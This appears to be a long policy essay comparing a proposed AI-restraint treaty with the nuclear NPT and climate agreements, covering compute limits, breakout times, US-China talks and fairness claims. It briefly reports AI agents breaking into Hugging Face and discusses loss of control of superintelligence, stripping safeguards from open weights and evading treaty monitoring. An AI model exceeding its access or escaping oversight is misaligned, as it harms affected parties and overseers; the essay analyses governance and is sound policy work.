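The three studies conflict less than they seem to because they measure different things. Fuhrmann counted agreements, and more than twenty of the countries that signed one on nuclear power never began building a power reactor. Miller counted power reactors and left out research reactors. Brown and Kaplow linked the danger to work on the fuel cycle. Together, the studies suggest that skills, research facilities and fuel-making carry more risk than a power station running on imported fuel. None of the studies could assign help at random, and so few countries have ever sought a bomb that reclassifying one or two can change a result. But the pattern is plausible, and it suggests sharing a technology's products while keeping control of the means of making them.

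### Four ways to share AI

A leading country could share AI as a hosted service, downloadable weights (a model's trained parameters), chips, or training know-how. The table compares how easily a recipient could misuse each. The order of risk depends on whether a treaty is meant to stop recipients from attacking someone with an existing model or from building a more capable one.

| Form of access | Use in an attack | Use in building more capable AI | Can the supplier take it back? |
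|---|---|---|---|
| Hosted service | Possible when the supplier's filters miss it | Limited, though a user can train another model on its answers | Yes, at once |
| Downloadable weights | Easy, since the user can strip out safeguards | A useful starting point | No |
| Chips | Only with a model to run on them | Essential at present | Only by seizing them, though they age within years |
| Training know-how | Indirect | Essential, and reduces the number of chips needed | No |

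The hosted service is the safest by either measure and the closest equivalent to imported reactor fuel. The supplier can see the requests, refuse some of them and end the service. If Miller is right about why energy programmes rarely lead to weapons, hosted access might even make a secret AI programme easier to spot.

If a treaty aims to prevent superintelligence, know-how is probably the worst thing to share. Chips are large, expensive and countable, whereas a trained engineer can go home with everything she has learned, as South Africa's bomb maker did. Scher and colleagues estimate that only thousands or tens of thousands of people have the skills to contribute to frontier AI research. A generous fellowship programme could increase that number considerably. If the treaty aims to prevent cyberattacks, sharing model weights is worse, because the recipient gets a finished tool that nobody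 can recall.

Hosting separates safe from dangerous use only while nobody publishes an equally good model. Epoch AI, a research group that tracks AI trends, estimated in May 2026 that open-weight models were four months behind the frontier. If that is right, a government that loses access to a hosted model can wait about four months and download something comparable, with no filter and no record of what it asks. A halt would not by itself fix this, because open-weight developers could keep catching up until they reached the level where the leaders had stopped. The treaty would therefore also need a rule against publishing any model that is dangerous to run.

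No such rule could control models already released with open weights, such as DeepSeek-R1 and OpenAI's gpt-oss-120B. Scher and colleagues estimate that the developers of these two models used about four and five times as much compute, respectively, as MIRI's draft treaty would allow for a new model.

### What the compute limits would stop

MIRI sets two limits below its ceiling of 10²⁴ FLOP. Anyone may train a model with less than 10²² FLOP without approval. Between 10²² FLOP and the ceiling, a developer must get approval, accept monitoring, and use only techniques on an approved list. Further training of models that existed before the treaty may use at most 10²³ FLOP.

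Limits on chips support these limits on training. Governments would find existing chips through mandatory reporting, sales records, electricity use, surprise inspections and whistleblowers, and would track new ones from the factory. Private owners could keep a cluster of up to 16 H100s, worth up to about $500,000 at 2025 prices, without supervision.

Sixteen chips can together do about 1.6 × 10¹⁶ operations a second. At half that speed, which would be a good rate for a real training run, an unsupervised owner could break the rule on approval (10²² FLOP) in 15 days and the rule on retraining older models (10²³ FLOP) in five months. The owner would struggle to break the main ceiling (10²⁴ FLOP), because reaching it would take four years.

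That protection weakens as training methods improve. Scher and colleagues cite a 2024 estimate that the compute needed for a given level of capability falls to a third each year. The table shows what would happen to the draft's limits if the trend continued.

| Years from now | Compute needed to match a 10²⁴ FLOP model of today | Time on 16 H100s | Largest unmonitored cluster that would give the original protection |
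|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 10²⁴ | 4 years | 16 chips |
| 1 | 3.3 × 10²³ | 16 months | 5 chips |
| 2 | 1.1 × 10²³ | 5 months | 2 chips |
| 3 | 3.7 × 10²² | 8 weeks | Less than one chip |
| 4 | 1.2 × 10²² | 18 days | Less than one chip |

Matching one of today's 10²⁴ FLOP models may be harmless, but the same trend brings more dangerous models within reach. If a system that could escape human control would take 10²⁷ FLOP with present methods, it would fit under the ceiling in a little over six years, well before a decades-long halt ended. The 2024 estimate may also be out of date. If the compute needed fell to a tenth each year, developers would reach the last row of the table in just under two years.

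By contrast, making 25 kilograms of uranium enriched to 90 per cent takes the same separative work as it did in 1945. Centrifuges have made each unit of work much cheaper, which has weakened the nuclear regime, but inspectors can still rely on the amount of work staying fixed.

In *Toward a Global Regime for Compute Governance*, Al Ramiah, Koopmanschap and colleagues (2025) suggest that an expert panel keep a broad set of capability tests and lower the thresholds whenever a developer reaches a known score with less compute. That is sensible for a few years. But the last column of the table shows that by the third year the panel would have to regulate single chips, and before long ordinary computers. The peaceful uses that the treaty was meant to protect would then need as much policing as the dangerous ones. Scher and colleagues doubt that anyone could monitor consumer machines and think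 it would be wrong to try.

This is why the MIRI draft restricts research as well as chips. If a ban slowed the improvement in training methods to 20 per cent a year, the fall shown in the table's first three years would take 18 years. A ban that mostly worked could still fail suddenly, because a single idea can greatly reduce the compute needed. The transformer, the network design behind today's language models, cut it by a factor of about seven. Scher and colleagues also worry that a limit on training would miss methods that get more out of a finished model by letting it run for longer.

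Breakout is a separate problem, and it may be worse for AI than for uranium. Suppose a country has 100,000 H100s running permitted models in a monitored data centre, and it expels the inspectors. At half speed, those chips could complete a 10²⁴ FLOP training run in under six hours and one a hundred times larger in 23 days. The country would also need data and skilled engineers, but it might have both. Scher and colleagues accept that leaving the chips in place may make breakout too quick. They say a country might need a decade or more to rebuild if governments scrapped the chips and the factories that make them. Their proposal keeps the chips, despite the greater risk, so that people can keep using the AI they already have.

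Better hardware might avoid the choice. A large training run needs thousands of chips to exchange data very quickly, whereas serving a model to customers can often be done with only a few chips at a time. Al Ramiah and colleagues discuss chips that would work only in small fixed groups or would shut down after a set number of operations. A country with such chips would be roughly like one with reactors but no fuel plant. However, Al Ramiah and colleagues say the hardware mechanisms are not all ready to deploy, and the MIRI plan begins with inspectors who have continuous physical access.

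### Whether narrow AI could play the part of clean energy

Climate negotiators have an easier version of this problem because clean energy can replace much of the polluting kind, as new gases replaced CFCs. Donors who pay for a poor country's solar panels can ask it to give up coal without giving up electricity, although steel, aviation and the need for power at night make this harder.

The closest counterpart in AI would be the narrow systems that the MIRI draft would still allow, each built for one job. The draft's research ban explicitly exempts uses such as self-driving cars. Narrow systems excel at some jobs. AlphaFold 2, Google DeepMind's system for predicting the shapes of proteins, changed a field of biology, and by most estimates its training took less than 10²² FLOP. A country could build something similar under the draft without asking permission.

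Narrow AI does well where people can define the task in advance, collect examples of it and check the answers, as with weather forecasting and reading X-rays. Those conditions don't hold for helping a village nurse with the full range of problems patients bring, or for running a small firm's accounts, contracts and website. Countries short of specialists would lose the most from doing without general models, and they are also short of the engineers who could build the many narrow systems needed to replace a general one.

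Narrow systems can still be dangerous. Software that designs helpful proteins may also design toxins, and a system trained only to find flaws in computer code would be very useful to an attacker. Narrowness protects against loss of human control much more than against deliberate misuse, since a program that predicts protein shapes cannot make plans and carry them out. Limiting AI to narrow systems would therefore address MIRI's main fear better than O'Keefe's worry about engineered pathogens.

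Dangerous AI is also hard to separate from useful AI in law. Scher and colleagues admit that their definition of AI may be too broad, since it should not cover spellcheckers. But if it covered only today's language models, researchers could switch to another approach. The draft therefore treats any unauthorised training above its limits as an attempt at superintelligence, whatever the developer's stated purpose. A hospital consortium could not train a purely medical system that needed 10²⁵ FLOP.

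Existing general models can do some of the unforeseen tasks that narrow systems cannot, and a treaty could make them available as a hosted service. Provided that they are not themselves dangerous, they seem a better candidate than narrow AI for the role that clean energy plays in climate bargains. How much people would lose by staying with these models is unknown.

### Evidence that would settle it

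Researchers could test how much poor countries would lose under the proposed ceiling. They could give some clinics, schools and small firms the newest general model, others a set of narrow tools, and others a general model trained under the ceiling, then compare the results after a year. If the model trained under the ceiling delivered most of the benefit, poor countries would lose little and the promise of peaceful use would be worth having. If each new generation of models made a large difference, poor countries would be giving up a great deal.

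The efficiency figures also need to be measured again. Each year, a laboratory could retrain models to the same test scores, using only published methods, and record how much compute this took. Knowing how past improvements were found would help even more. If most required experiments on thousands of chips, the limits on chips would slow research without much policing of researchers. If most were found on a few machines, even a strict treaty might last only a few years.

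Governments could also test breakout directly by giving a team of engineers a monitored data centre and seeing how long the team took to start a forbidden training run, and whether inspectors noticed. Nuclear negotiators can calculate the equivalent time from a country's uranium stock and centrifuges. Without a similar estimate, members of an AI treaty would be unsure how much warning they would have if another member broke it.

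The most important test is of models below the compute ceiling. Evaluators should give them every available tool, unlimited running time and expert help, and see whether they can carry out a catastrophic attack or do AI research without people. If none comes close, compute is a workable dividing line for now. If even one succeeds, the ceiling of 10²⁴ is too high, and lowering it would not withdraw a model whose weights were already public.

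## How many countries must take part for restraint to hold

Even a well-chosen compute ceiling offers no protection if the wrong country ignores it. The damage a holdout can do depends on how countries' efforts combine. The economist Scott Barrett classifies international problems on that basis in his book *Why Cooperate?*.

### Total effort and the weakest link

Barrett treats cutting greenhouse gases as an aggregate effort, meaning the result depends on the sum of all countries' efforts. Suppose, with invented numbers, that the world emits 100 units a year and the hundred countries that emit least account for 3 of them. If every country halves its emissions, the total falls to 50. If the hundred smallest emitters refuse, it falls to 51.5. The treaty would still achieve 97 per cent of the intended cut, even though more than half the world's countries had ignored it.

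Eradicating polio is a weakest-link problem, because the country that does least decides the result for everyone. If all countries but one wipe out the virus, travellers can carry it back from the last one, so the others have to keep vaccinating. Since a failed state can be the weak link, Barrett suggests that a stable community of states may itself be a collective good.

If a single superintelligence could kill everyone, preventing one is a weakest-link problem too. Suppose a treaty bans superintelligence, and each country able to build one has a 1 per cent chance each year of doing so anyway. The table gives the chance that nobody has built one after 20 years. In the last column, inspectors and other governments stop nine attempts in ten.

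| Countries able to build it | Chance that nobody does, without enforcement | Chance with enforcement |
|---|---|---|
| 2 | 67% | 96% |
| 10 | 13% | 82% |
| 50 | Less than 0.01% | 37% |

These rates are also invented, and the calculation assumes that each government decides independently. Several governments would probably be tempted at the same time, so the figures are somewhat too pessimistic. But the general pattern doesn't depend on the exact rates. The outcome depends mostly on how many countries could build a superintelligence, rather than how many sign the treaty. A hundred more signatures from countries without chips would not change the middle column, although those countries could help with enforcement.

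### Where nuclear weapons and AI belong

Barrett has a separate category, mutual restraint, for agreements about what states ought not to do. Nuclear and AI treaties both belong in it, but they differ in how many violations they could withstand.

Nuclear non-proliferation falls between cutting emissions and eradicating polio in how many countries must take part. Each new nuclear power makes war more dangerous and may tempt its neighbours to follow, but it doesn't undo everyone else's restraint. As Robichaud recounts in Asterisk, President Kennedy warned in 1963 that 15 to 25 states might have military nuclear capabilities by the 1970s. After India's test in 1974, the CIA listed ten more countries that might acquire nuclear weapons. Only Pakistan, South Africa and North Korea have acquired the bomb since then, and South Africa gave it up.

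The NPT also began with large gaps in its membership. France and China, two of the five states it recognised as nuclear powers, declined to join at first, as did Argentina, Brazil, India, Israel, Pakistan and South Africa. Membership had grown to 91 by 1975 and is now 191. Robichaud describes the early treaty as "more signal than barrier" and advises people working on AI not to despair if the first rules look weak. That advice is reasonable if the world can recover from some failures, but less helpful if the first failure is fatal.

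If MIRI is right about the danger, restraining superintelligence is like eradicating polio, in that every country must take part. Even so, MIRI's Barnett and Scher (2025), in *AI Governance to Avoid Extinction*, list as an open question how international a halt needs to be, and how quickly.

The number of countries needed may change over time. In September 2026 President Trump said that the United States led China by "at least a year, maybe a year and a half", according to CBS News' *Trump and Xi agree to set up AI safety channel*. If he is right and only American companies stopped, Chinese developers would need at least a year to reach the point where the Americans stopped. If Kapoor and Narayanan are right that followers are only months behind, a halt by one country would cause a much shorter delay. In either case partial participation would help at first, as it does with emissions, but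 would become worthless once a country outside the treaty got close to a superintelligence, and nobody knows how soon that could happen.

People who reject MIRI's premise would place AI closer to emissions. If the main danger is ordinary cybercrime, the harm depends on how many attackers there are and how well their targets defend themselves, so one more careless country adds only slightly to the harm. Barnett and Scher doubt that defence can work this well in general, because they think some technologies, such as biological weapons, are much easier to attack with than to defend against. If they are right, an AI model that helped someone start a pandemic would threaten every country even if it were not superintelligent.

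### Who could build frontier AI now

Companies in the United States and China still produce most frontier AI models. Cai and Guan find that the spread of national AI strategies and of open-source programming in other regions has not fundamentally changed this.

Counts of data centres give a rougher picture. Cai and Guan cite two sources for the American total, one giving more than 5,400 and the other 4,438. In the second, Germany and the United Kingdom come next with about 500 each. These totals include data centres that have nothing to do with AI. Computing power is a better measure, but the figures are older. Epoch AI's survey of AI supercomputers in early 2025 found about 75 per cent of their combined power in the United States and 15 per cent in China. The survey covered no more than a fifth of the world's total.

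The supply chain is even narrower, since Nvidia, TSMC and ASML answer to three governments: the United States, Taiwan and the Netherlands. Belfield concludes that international rules could focus on five to ten of the world's biggest companies. In 2024 he also expected cost to keep others out. If the trends of that time continued, the largest training run of 2030 could need tens of millions of chips and five gigawatts of electricity, as much as a city of a million people uses. The investment would be hundreds of billions of dollars.

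A restraint treaty could therefore start with two members, the United States and China. Belfield says this would change if bigger training runs stopped producing better models, if developers found much more efficient methods, or if they learned to train a model across many scattered sites.

More efficient methods alone could end it quickly. Suppose a dangerous system needs 10²⁷ FLOP. Training it in 100 days would take about 230,000 H100 chips running at half speed, at a cost of roughly $7 billion at 2025 prices. If the compute needed falls by two-thirds each year, the chips would cost about $260 million after three years and $30 million after five, even if chip prices stay the same. Almost any government could find $30 million for a project that few would fund at $7 billion. The world could move from the first row of the table above to well below the last in five years.

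### Restraint without consent

While the supply chain remains concentrated, a leading country can restrain others without their agreement. On 16 November 2026 the US Commerce Department announced a rule to stop Chinese companies from using advanced American chips through data centres in third countries. The rule requires licences for shipments of these chips to Singapore, Malaysia, Thailand, Indonesia and Brazil, but exempts companies headquartered in the United States, according to Head Topics' *Trump and Xi Show Warmth at APEC*. Malaysia did not have to agree to the rule, yet a Malaysian company may need an American licence for chips that an American competitor can install in the same city without one.

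Global Times' *Xi meets Trump, calling for continued efforts to steer China-US relations* (2026) reports that China's foreign and commerce ministries both objected. Washington already restricts direct chip sales to China. The best chip Chinese companies can buy under licence is Nvidia's H200, and Trump has suggested allowing sales of the newer Blackwell chips in two or three years, once they are no longer the most advanced.

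How long such controls will work depends on how fast China can build its own chips. In AsiaOne's *Trump, Xi agreed that military AI decisions should involve humans, Bessent says* (2026), US Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent says that Chinese companies have ordered few H200s while China develops its own supply, and that China is "probably many years behind". He has an obvious interest in saying that American controls are working. The controls also give Chinese companies a reason to stop depending on American suppliers, after which Washington would have less to withhold.

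For a treaty on superintelligence, export controls have a more basic flaw, which is that they can restrain almost every country except the one that imposes them, and that country is one of the two most likely to build superintelligence. Barnett and Scher consider an extreme version, in which the American government races to build advanced AI and then uses it to control development everywhere else. They credit this plan with limiting the spread of dangerous capabilities, but say it carries high risks of losing control of the AI, of war and of a lasting bad regime.

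They rate loss of control as a medium risk if countries instead restrain each other by threatening to sabotage rival projects. This would need little formal cooperation and, unlike export controls, could also restrain those in the lead. But each side would have to be able to monitor its rivals' projects and sabotage them. That is probably possible while training takes many thousands of chips, but would become harder if a few hundred were enough.

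### The NPT as a joint project of two superpowers

The usual account of the NPT is that countries accepted restraint in return for benefits. In *Collusion and the Nuclear Nonproliferation Regime* (2015), Andrew Coe and Jane Vaynman argue that joint coercion by the superpowers was just as important. In their view, the United States and the Soviet Union had to work together, like members of a cartel, to force some states to comply. The two superpowers could manage this only if most other states complied willingly because the terms were acceptable.

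Suppose, for illustration, that forcing one country to comply costs the superpowers 10 units a year and that they are willing to spend 100. They can then coerce at most ten holdouts. If 60 countries object to the treaty, the superpowers must improve the terms until at least 50 accept, and can then coerce the rest. On this theory the superpowers need both bribery and force, because force alone would be too expensive and some countries would refuse any bribe the superpowers were willing to pay.

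Coe and Vaynman trace the superpowers' motive for limiting proliferation to their early experience of it, which disrupted their own alliances. France and China, for example, both built a bomb and pursued policies that their former patrons disliked. After that, the United States had reason to worry about its ally West Germany building a bomb, and the Soviet Union about its ally Poland doing the same.

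The evidence includes the history of the negotiations and a data set of how the superpowers reacted when states refused to join the treaty or broke it. Coe and Vaynman conclude that the regime substantially reduced proliferation, contrary to earlier studies. Data on reactions can show that the superpowers acted together, but it is harder to show how many countries would have built a bomb if the superpowers had not. Robichaud's history fits the theory fairly well. He describes a "tacit partnership" in which the United States protected allies that gave up nuclear weapons, while the Soviet Union suppressed its own allies' nuclear ambitions.

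Scholars still dispute how much of the non-proliferation effort was joint. In an H-Diplo/ISSF roundtable, Coe criticises Nicholas Miller for neglecting the Soviet role. Another participant, Sarkar, asks why Chinese and Indian nuclear tests alarmed American policymakers so much more than British and French tests, and whether this reflected a divide between North and South. A country asked to accept AI restraint today might well ask whether the request reflects the same divide.

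### Whether Washington and Beijing are doing the same

MIRI's draft treaty relies on the United States and China forming this kind of partnership. The two governments have at least begun to talk. *The US has proposed an AI incident alert system to China* (Stanciuc, 2026) reports that Bessent met Chinese officials in Manhattan on 20 September 2026 and proposed that the two countries alert each other to AI incidents. The proposal did not address American controls on chip exports.

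Trump and China's president, Xi Jinping, then met in Washington and agreed to set up a regular dialogue on AI's risks and benefits, as well as a channel for communicating about incidents. ChinaTechNews.com's *U.S. And China Vow Greater Cooperation On AI* (2026) quotes both governments' announcements, which are nearly identical except that Trump prefers to call the technology "super intelligence". Both governments promised another exchange in or by November.

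The plans became slightly more specific before that deadline. In a speech on 10 November, Bessent said he expected the two sides to share methods of testing advanced models before release and of keeping human judgement in command, according to The Straits Times' *US and China should stay clear-eyed on AI cooperation and competition* (2026). A week later, EconoTimes' *U.S.-China AI Talks Are Due in November, but Alert Thresholds Remain Unclear* (2026) noted that neither government had publicly said who would staff the alert channel or what would happen after an alert.

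When Trump and Xi met again in Shenzhen on 19 November, Xi called for the two countries to coordinate against AI safety risks and keep AI under human control. Bessent said afterwards that the leaders had agreed that no major military operation should begin without human involvement. But VOA's *US, China leaders agree on human control of military SI* reports that no written statement released after the talks included this agreement. As of early December, neither government appears to have announced a formal session of the dialogue. Trump and Xi are due to meet again at the G20 summit in Miami in mid-December.

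So far, the two countries have agreed to warn each other and perhaps to compare safety tests. Neither has promised to limit what it builds, and they have no common policy on what third countries may have. This looks much more like the hotline that Washington and Moscow agreed to set up in 1963 than like the NPT. The hotline limited no weapons, but the NPT followed five years later, so a modest first agreement doesn't rule out a stronger one.

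The two countries' interests are a bigger obstacle than the thin agenda. In the 1960s both superpowers wanted to keep the bomb from third countries. Today the United States is trying to keep its best chips from China. Roytburg (2026) reports in *The U.S. and China are quietly talking AI guardrails* that China is courting the rest of the world with open-source AI. An agreement between the two to keep AI from other countries doesn't work if one of them gives it away. Bessent still says American companies must keep their lead as the best defence against "dangerous" Chinese models, and Trump told reporters in September that he was "not looking to open it up".

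This might change if a third party used an open-weight model in a serious attack on both countries, much as India's 1974 nuclear test led nuclear exporters to coordinate. Joint rules against publishing dangerous models, or matching controls on chip sales to third countries, would be much better evidence of a cartel than another summit.

### What poorer countries can bargain with

In Stafford and Trager's model, a leader shares technology only with a laggard close enough to threaten it. Most poor countries can't make that threat with AI, and most couldn't make it with nuclear weapons in the 1960s. In early 1963, US Defense Secretary Robert McNamara named eight countries that might acquire nuclear weapons within a decade: China, Sweden, India, Australia, Japan, South Africa, Germany and Israel. But the NPT set the same terms for all non-nuclear states, so weaker countries benefited from the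 bargaining power of stronger ones, and Article IV gave Ghana and Bolivia the same right to civilian nuclear technology as Sweden.

Other countries might benefit from an AI treaty if countries such as Japan and South Korea insisted on terms that applied to everyone. But the leading AI powers would probably find it easier to satisfy Japan, South Korea and similar countries separately. Robichaud cites archival research by Jonathan Hunt suggesting that the superpowers did something similar before, making additional bargains within their alliances to keep regional powers from going nuclear.

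Poorer countries could still withhold things the leaders need. Some have sites and electricity for data centres, and the American rule of November 2026 suggests that sites in Malaysia and Brazil matter enough to police. Governments there could refuse to admit inspectors, or ask for something in return for admitting them. But this leverage is greatest while AI companies are expanding. If a treaty halted new training, the companies would need fewer sites and less electricity, so poorer countries would have less to offer just when they wanted to bargain.

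Control over minerals can give a country strong leverage. China put export controls on rare earths in 2025 in response to American tariffs, and the White House was still trying to get shipments back to "appropriate levels" in September 2026. China could do this because it dominates both the mining and the processing of rare earths. The Democratic Republic of Congo mines most of the world's cobalt, but Chinese companies refine most of it, so Congo has less control over who gets it.

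Helping to stop chip smuggling may be the best thing the poorest countries can offer, because that help is valuable even if they aren't good at AI. Smugglers can send chips through any port with weak customs checks, so the leading AI countries have a reason to pay for stronger checks there. That money might not cover much more than customs officers and scanners, though. Belfield also discusses chips that report their own location, which would reduce the leading countries' need for local help.

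The value of legitimacy is harder to estimate, but Coe and Vaynman's theory suggests it matters somewhat. If the leaders have the means to coerce only a few countries, a large group that refused together could force them to offer better terms, which no member could do alone. But each member would be tempted to leave the group for a private deal. Because the Global South is so varied, Cai and Guan doubt it will form such a bloc soon. They think its countries are more likely to cooperate loosely on particular issues, such as affordable computing power, open models and data in local languages. The leaders could satisfy that kind of coalition with cheap computing time and data projects, without giving it any say over who may build frontier AI.

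## Which claims to fairness each template supports

A government with little bargaining power may still have a good argument for better terms. If Coe and Vaynman are right that the leaders can coerce only a few countries, the leaders have a practical reason to listen. But an argument that works for plutonium or carbon dioxide can fail for AI if it depends on a fact that isn't true of AI.

### What countries earn by holding back

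The simplest claim is that a country that gives something up should get something in return. The NPT's promise of civilian technology rests on this. For AI, this would work only if the leaders could share the benefits without the danger. Hosted access to existing models would allow that, at least until somebody publishes an equally good model. But Bolivia, unlike Sweden, could not have built the bomb it gave up, so on a strict reading it was owed almost nothing in return. Most poor countries could not build frontier AI either. They have a better argument under the climate treaties, which promise finance and technology partly on the basis of need.

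Countries that hold back can also ask the leading countries to hold back. The NPT supports this claim only weakly, through its promise of disarmament talks, and a famous complaint about that came from India. In *Against Nuclear Apartheid*, Jaswant Singh (1998), an adviser to India's prime minister, defended the five nuclear tests the country had carried out that May.

Singh started from the idea that every nation's security interests are equally legitimate. The five recognised nuclear powers kept their weapons because they thought deterrence made them safer, and he asked why it would not do the same for India. He would have accepted either universal disarmament or equal security for everyone. He thought the NPT offered neither, and that its members made the five powers' privilege permanent by extending the treaty indefinitely in 1995.

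Singh also listed the parts of the world that nuclear weapons protected. Nuclear powers protected the states "from Vancouver to Vladivostok", and the American deterrent also covered the rest of the Americas, Japan, South Korea and Australasia. China had its own weapons. Only Africa and southern Asia were without this protection, and Singh called these unequal standards of security "a sort of international nuclear apartheid".

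An article in the magazine Himal Southasian dismissed such arguments as excuses. India's relations with China, Bangladesh and Sri Lanka had improved before the tests, and its governments had long called nuclear deterrence "abhorrent". Singh's argument could be sound even if it was an excuse, but it has a gap. India's bomb made India more equal to China and left Bangladesh and Nepal as India had been, without a bomb and next to a country that had one. If every country sought equality this way, all of them would be in more danger. Singh's premise therefore supports disarmament by the five recognised nuclear powers much better than it supports another arsenal.

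Whether the charge carries over to AI depends on which danger a treaty is meant to prevent. If the worry is that a hostile state will use frontier AI to attack others, an Indian minister could ask why American frontier AI is safe and Indian frontier AI is not. There is no good answer under O'Keefe's and Belfield's plans, which let the leading companies keep building. If the worry is that people will lose control of a superintelligence, the answer is that it is unsafe whoever builds it, but that is believable only if the leaders stop too. AI could also have a counterpart to the nuclear umbrella, if some countries had allies that ran frontier models on their behalf. A country without such an ally would be much worse off, roughly the position Singh described for India.

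A claim to equal treatment is stronger than a claim to reciprocal restraint because it requires the same rules for every country, not just some sacrifice from each side. Neither template supports it, because both give different countries different duties. An equal ban on frontier AI would satisfy the claim better, but only for future systems.

### Who should pay for the past

The most distinctive claim in climate politics is that whoever caused the problem should pay for it. In *Global environment and international inequality* (1999), the philosopher Henry Shue starts from the rule that children should clean up their own mess. He argues that if a country has taken unfair advantage of others by imposing costs on them without their consent, those others may demand that it carry extra burdens at least as large as that advantage.

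The usual objections are that early emitters did not know about global warming and that most of them are dead. Shue answers the first by separating punishment from responsibility. A Victorian factory owner who could not have known what carbon dioxide does would not deserve a fine, but someone who breaks something and expects others to clean it up treats them as servants. Shue answers the second by saying that people in rich countries still benefit from what earlier generations built. A child born in Belgium in 1975 could expect better medical care, food and schooling than one born in Bangladesh that year, largely because Belgium had industrialised.

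Caney (2005), in *Cosmopolitan Justice, Responsibility, and Global Climate Change*, rejects both answers. He thinks that charging people for harm they could not have foreseen protects the victims' interests but ignores the payers'. His objection to the Belgian example is what philosophers call the non-identity problem. Without industrialisation, different people would have met and had different children, so today's Belgians would not exist, and we cannot say that any of them would otherwise have been worse off.

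One reply is that Belgium itself benefited, since the country would have existed either way. But this makes individuals pay for decisions they had no part in. Caney imagines a family that sent a son to Eton several generations ago, and says it would be bizarre to give that man's descendant a worse education than other children to even things out.

Caney keeps the polluter-pays principle for emissions since 1990, when he thinks ignorance stopped being an excuse, and supplements it with duties for the most advantaged people in the world. Those people would cover the harm done by polluters who are dead, were excusably ignorant or refuse to pay, and would build institutions that discourage future cheating. Legal Planet's *Responsibility for Historic Harm* (2018) reaches a similar date from American tort law. Under the negligence test, a company is liable if a reasonable person could have foreseen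 the harm, and climate change was foreseeable by 1990 if not earlier.

Some companies knew of the danger much sooner. *Climate Justice and the Moral Relevance of the Past* (Caney, 2024) cites a scientific committee's 1965 warning to President Johnson that carbon dioxide would cause dangerous changes to the climate. The head of the American Petroleum Institute quoted the committee's findings to his members that same year.

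These objections have little force for AI. The people who built frontier AI are alive, and most of their companies still exist. They also can't claim they were unaware of the risks, because in May 2023 the heads of OpenAI, Google DeepMind and Anthropic signed a public statement that ranked the risk of extinction from AI with pandemics and nuclear war.

Deciding whom to charge is also easier with AI than with climate change. Caney points out that the "polluter" in climate change could be an individual, a company, a state or the international system. With AI, a few companies made most of the important decisions. In his 2024 article, he extends the principle to anyone who contributes to a problem, including companies that block solutions to it. For AI, that might include chipmakers and investors.

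He remains sceptical about making all citizens pay for what their state did. He thinks that would require, at a minimum, that they had an equal and meaningful say, free from manipulation, in a system that served everyone impartially and in which companies did not determine policy. American voters never decided to build frontier AI. A treaty that made AI companies pay would fit this argument much better than the climate convention's list of countries.

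### What past AI development used up

So the philosophers' main difficulties with historical responsibility mostly disappear for AI. Unfortunately for the claim, much of the harm disappears too.

The atmosphere can hold only so much carbon dioxide before warming passes a given level. Because much of the gas stays there for centuries, a tonne that Britain emitted in 1900 leaves less room for India today. This makes it possible to measure Britain's climate debt. By contrast, an American AI model trained in 2023 does not reduce Kenya's room to train one in 2027. The developers used much of the internet as training data, but it is still there for the next developer. They did use up chips and electricity, but they paid for those.

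AI leaders have made a treaty harder to police, which is the closest parallel to early emitters using up the carbon budget. Their research has reduced the compute that a dangerous model would need, so inspectors may have to visit universities in countries that never trained anything dangerous. This burden on other countries is small compared with drought and flooding, though, and the same research made AI cheaper for latecomers.

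A better argument might be that the leaders exposed everybody to a risk without asking. Suppose a training run had a 1 in 1,000 chance of doing $1 trillion of damage, but nothing went wrong. The expected damage was $1 billion, but it is hard to say who is owed that money. A driver who runs a red light and hits nobody may get a fine, but he does not owe the pedestrians compensation. Past risk is a good reason to blame the people who took it and to stop them from taking more risks, but a weaker reason to say they owe a debt.

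It can support a smaller claim. A hospital that pays for better defences against AI-assisted hackers has lost money even if it is never attacked. People have also suffered some actual harm, as when OpenAI's agents broke into Hugging Face. Courts or a treaty body could add up these losses, but for most poor countries the total would be far below what they hope to gain from AI.

Poor countries could instead say that the leaders made a ban necessary sooner. If the leaders had gone more slowly, others would have had more time to catch up before a ban took effect. If a ban costs a country $2 billion a year and starts 20 years early, the country could claim up to $40 billion. This seems to be the best version of the historical argument, because the harm comes from the ban itself and does not depend on a disaster. But nobody knows how much later the ban could have started. Slower progress by the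 leaders would also have left the claimant with worse AI in the meantime, and another country might have pushed ahead instead.

Benefiting from a lead is an even weaker basis for a claim. The principle that beneficiaries should pay applies only when the policy that benefited them also harmed somebody else. If there was no harm, American officials could cite John Rawls's example, discussed by Caney, of one society that industrialises and another that chooses a pastoral life. Rawls thought that justice did not require the rich society to assist the poor one. The example makes the leaders' position look fairer than it is, because Chad never had the option of building a company like Nvidia, but it does show that being ahead is not wrong in itself.

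The leaders can also say that others have shared the benefits. In the climate case, Shue replies that poor countries had to pay for most of what they received from industrial ones, often by going into debt. This reply is weaker for AI, because anyone can download an open-weight model for free.

### Claims that don't depend on fault

Shue has another principle that does not depend on the past. When everybody must contribute to a common effort, those with the most resources should normally contribute the most. He imagines three parties with incomes of $9,000, $3,000 and $900 a year, the poorest of whom lives where nobody can survive on less than $750. If everyone pays a third, the richest pays ten times as much as the poorest, but the poorest is left with $600.

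Ability to pay carries over to AI better than historical responsibility does, since it requires only a common effort and unequal wealth. Epoch AI found that five American companies owned 71 per cent of the world's AI compute at the end of 2025, so negotiators could easily identify parties able to pay. But the principle would also require Norway and Qatar to pay, though they did little to create the danger. And it assumes that governments accept the effort as their own, which the Nigerian government, for one, apparently does not.

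Shue compares rich states that want help with the climate to a homeowner who asks a starving man to stop looking for food and mend the roof. The comparison is less apt for superintelligence, because poor states share the danger. Still, a government whose people are dying of malaria can reasonably put malaria first. Shue concludes that people without enough for a decent life should not bear even the costs of their own cooperation. For an AI treaty, this would mean that someone else pays for poor countries' chip registers and customs scanners.

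The right to development adds a claim to engage in the restricted activity, which in the climate case is emitting greenhouse gases. In *Subsistence Emissions and Luxury Emissions* (1993), Shue objected to cutting emissions wherever it was cheapest, because that would treat emissions that meet vital needs the same as frivolous ones. As *Subsistence protection and mitigation ambition* explains, the distinction defended people who could afford only fossil fuels, since carbon markets might have priced them out of energy. Clean energy can now be just as affordable. The underlying claim was therefore to energy, and it extended to emissions only while people had no other way to get that energy.

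The same test works for AI. People may have a claim to the diagnosis or teaching that AI can provide, but they have a claim to frontier training only if nothing safer would provide these benefits. A clinic that can use an existing model does not need its government to train a new one. The right to development is a strong reason to let poor countries run AI and have the chips for it, but a weak reason to let them build frontier models. The case would be harder if only a future model could find a cure, but even then the right to develop would not include a right to endanger everyone else. *Share Benefits and Burdens Equitably* (Shue, 2015) argues that an outdated idea of sovereignty, which lets nations ignore the vital interests of people far away, underlies both the denial of historical responsibility and the assumption of a licence to develop.

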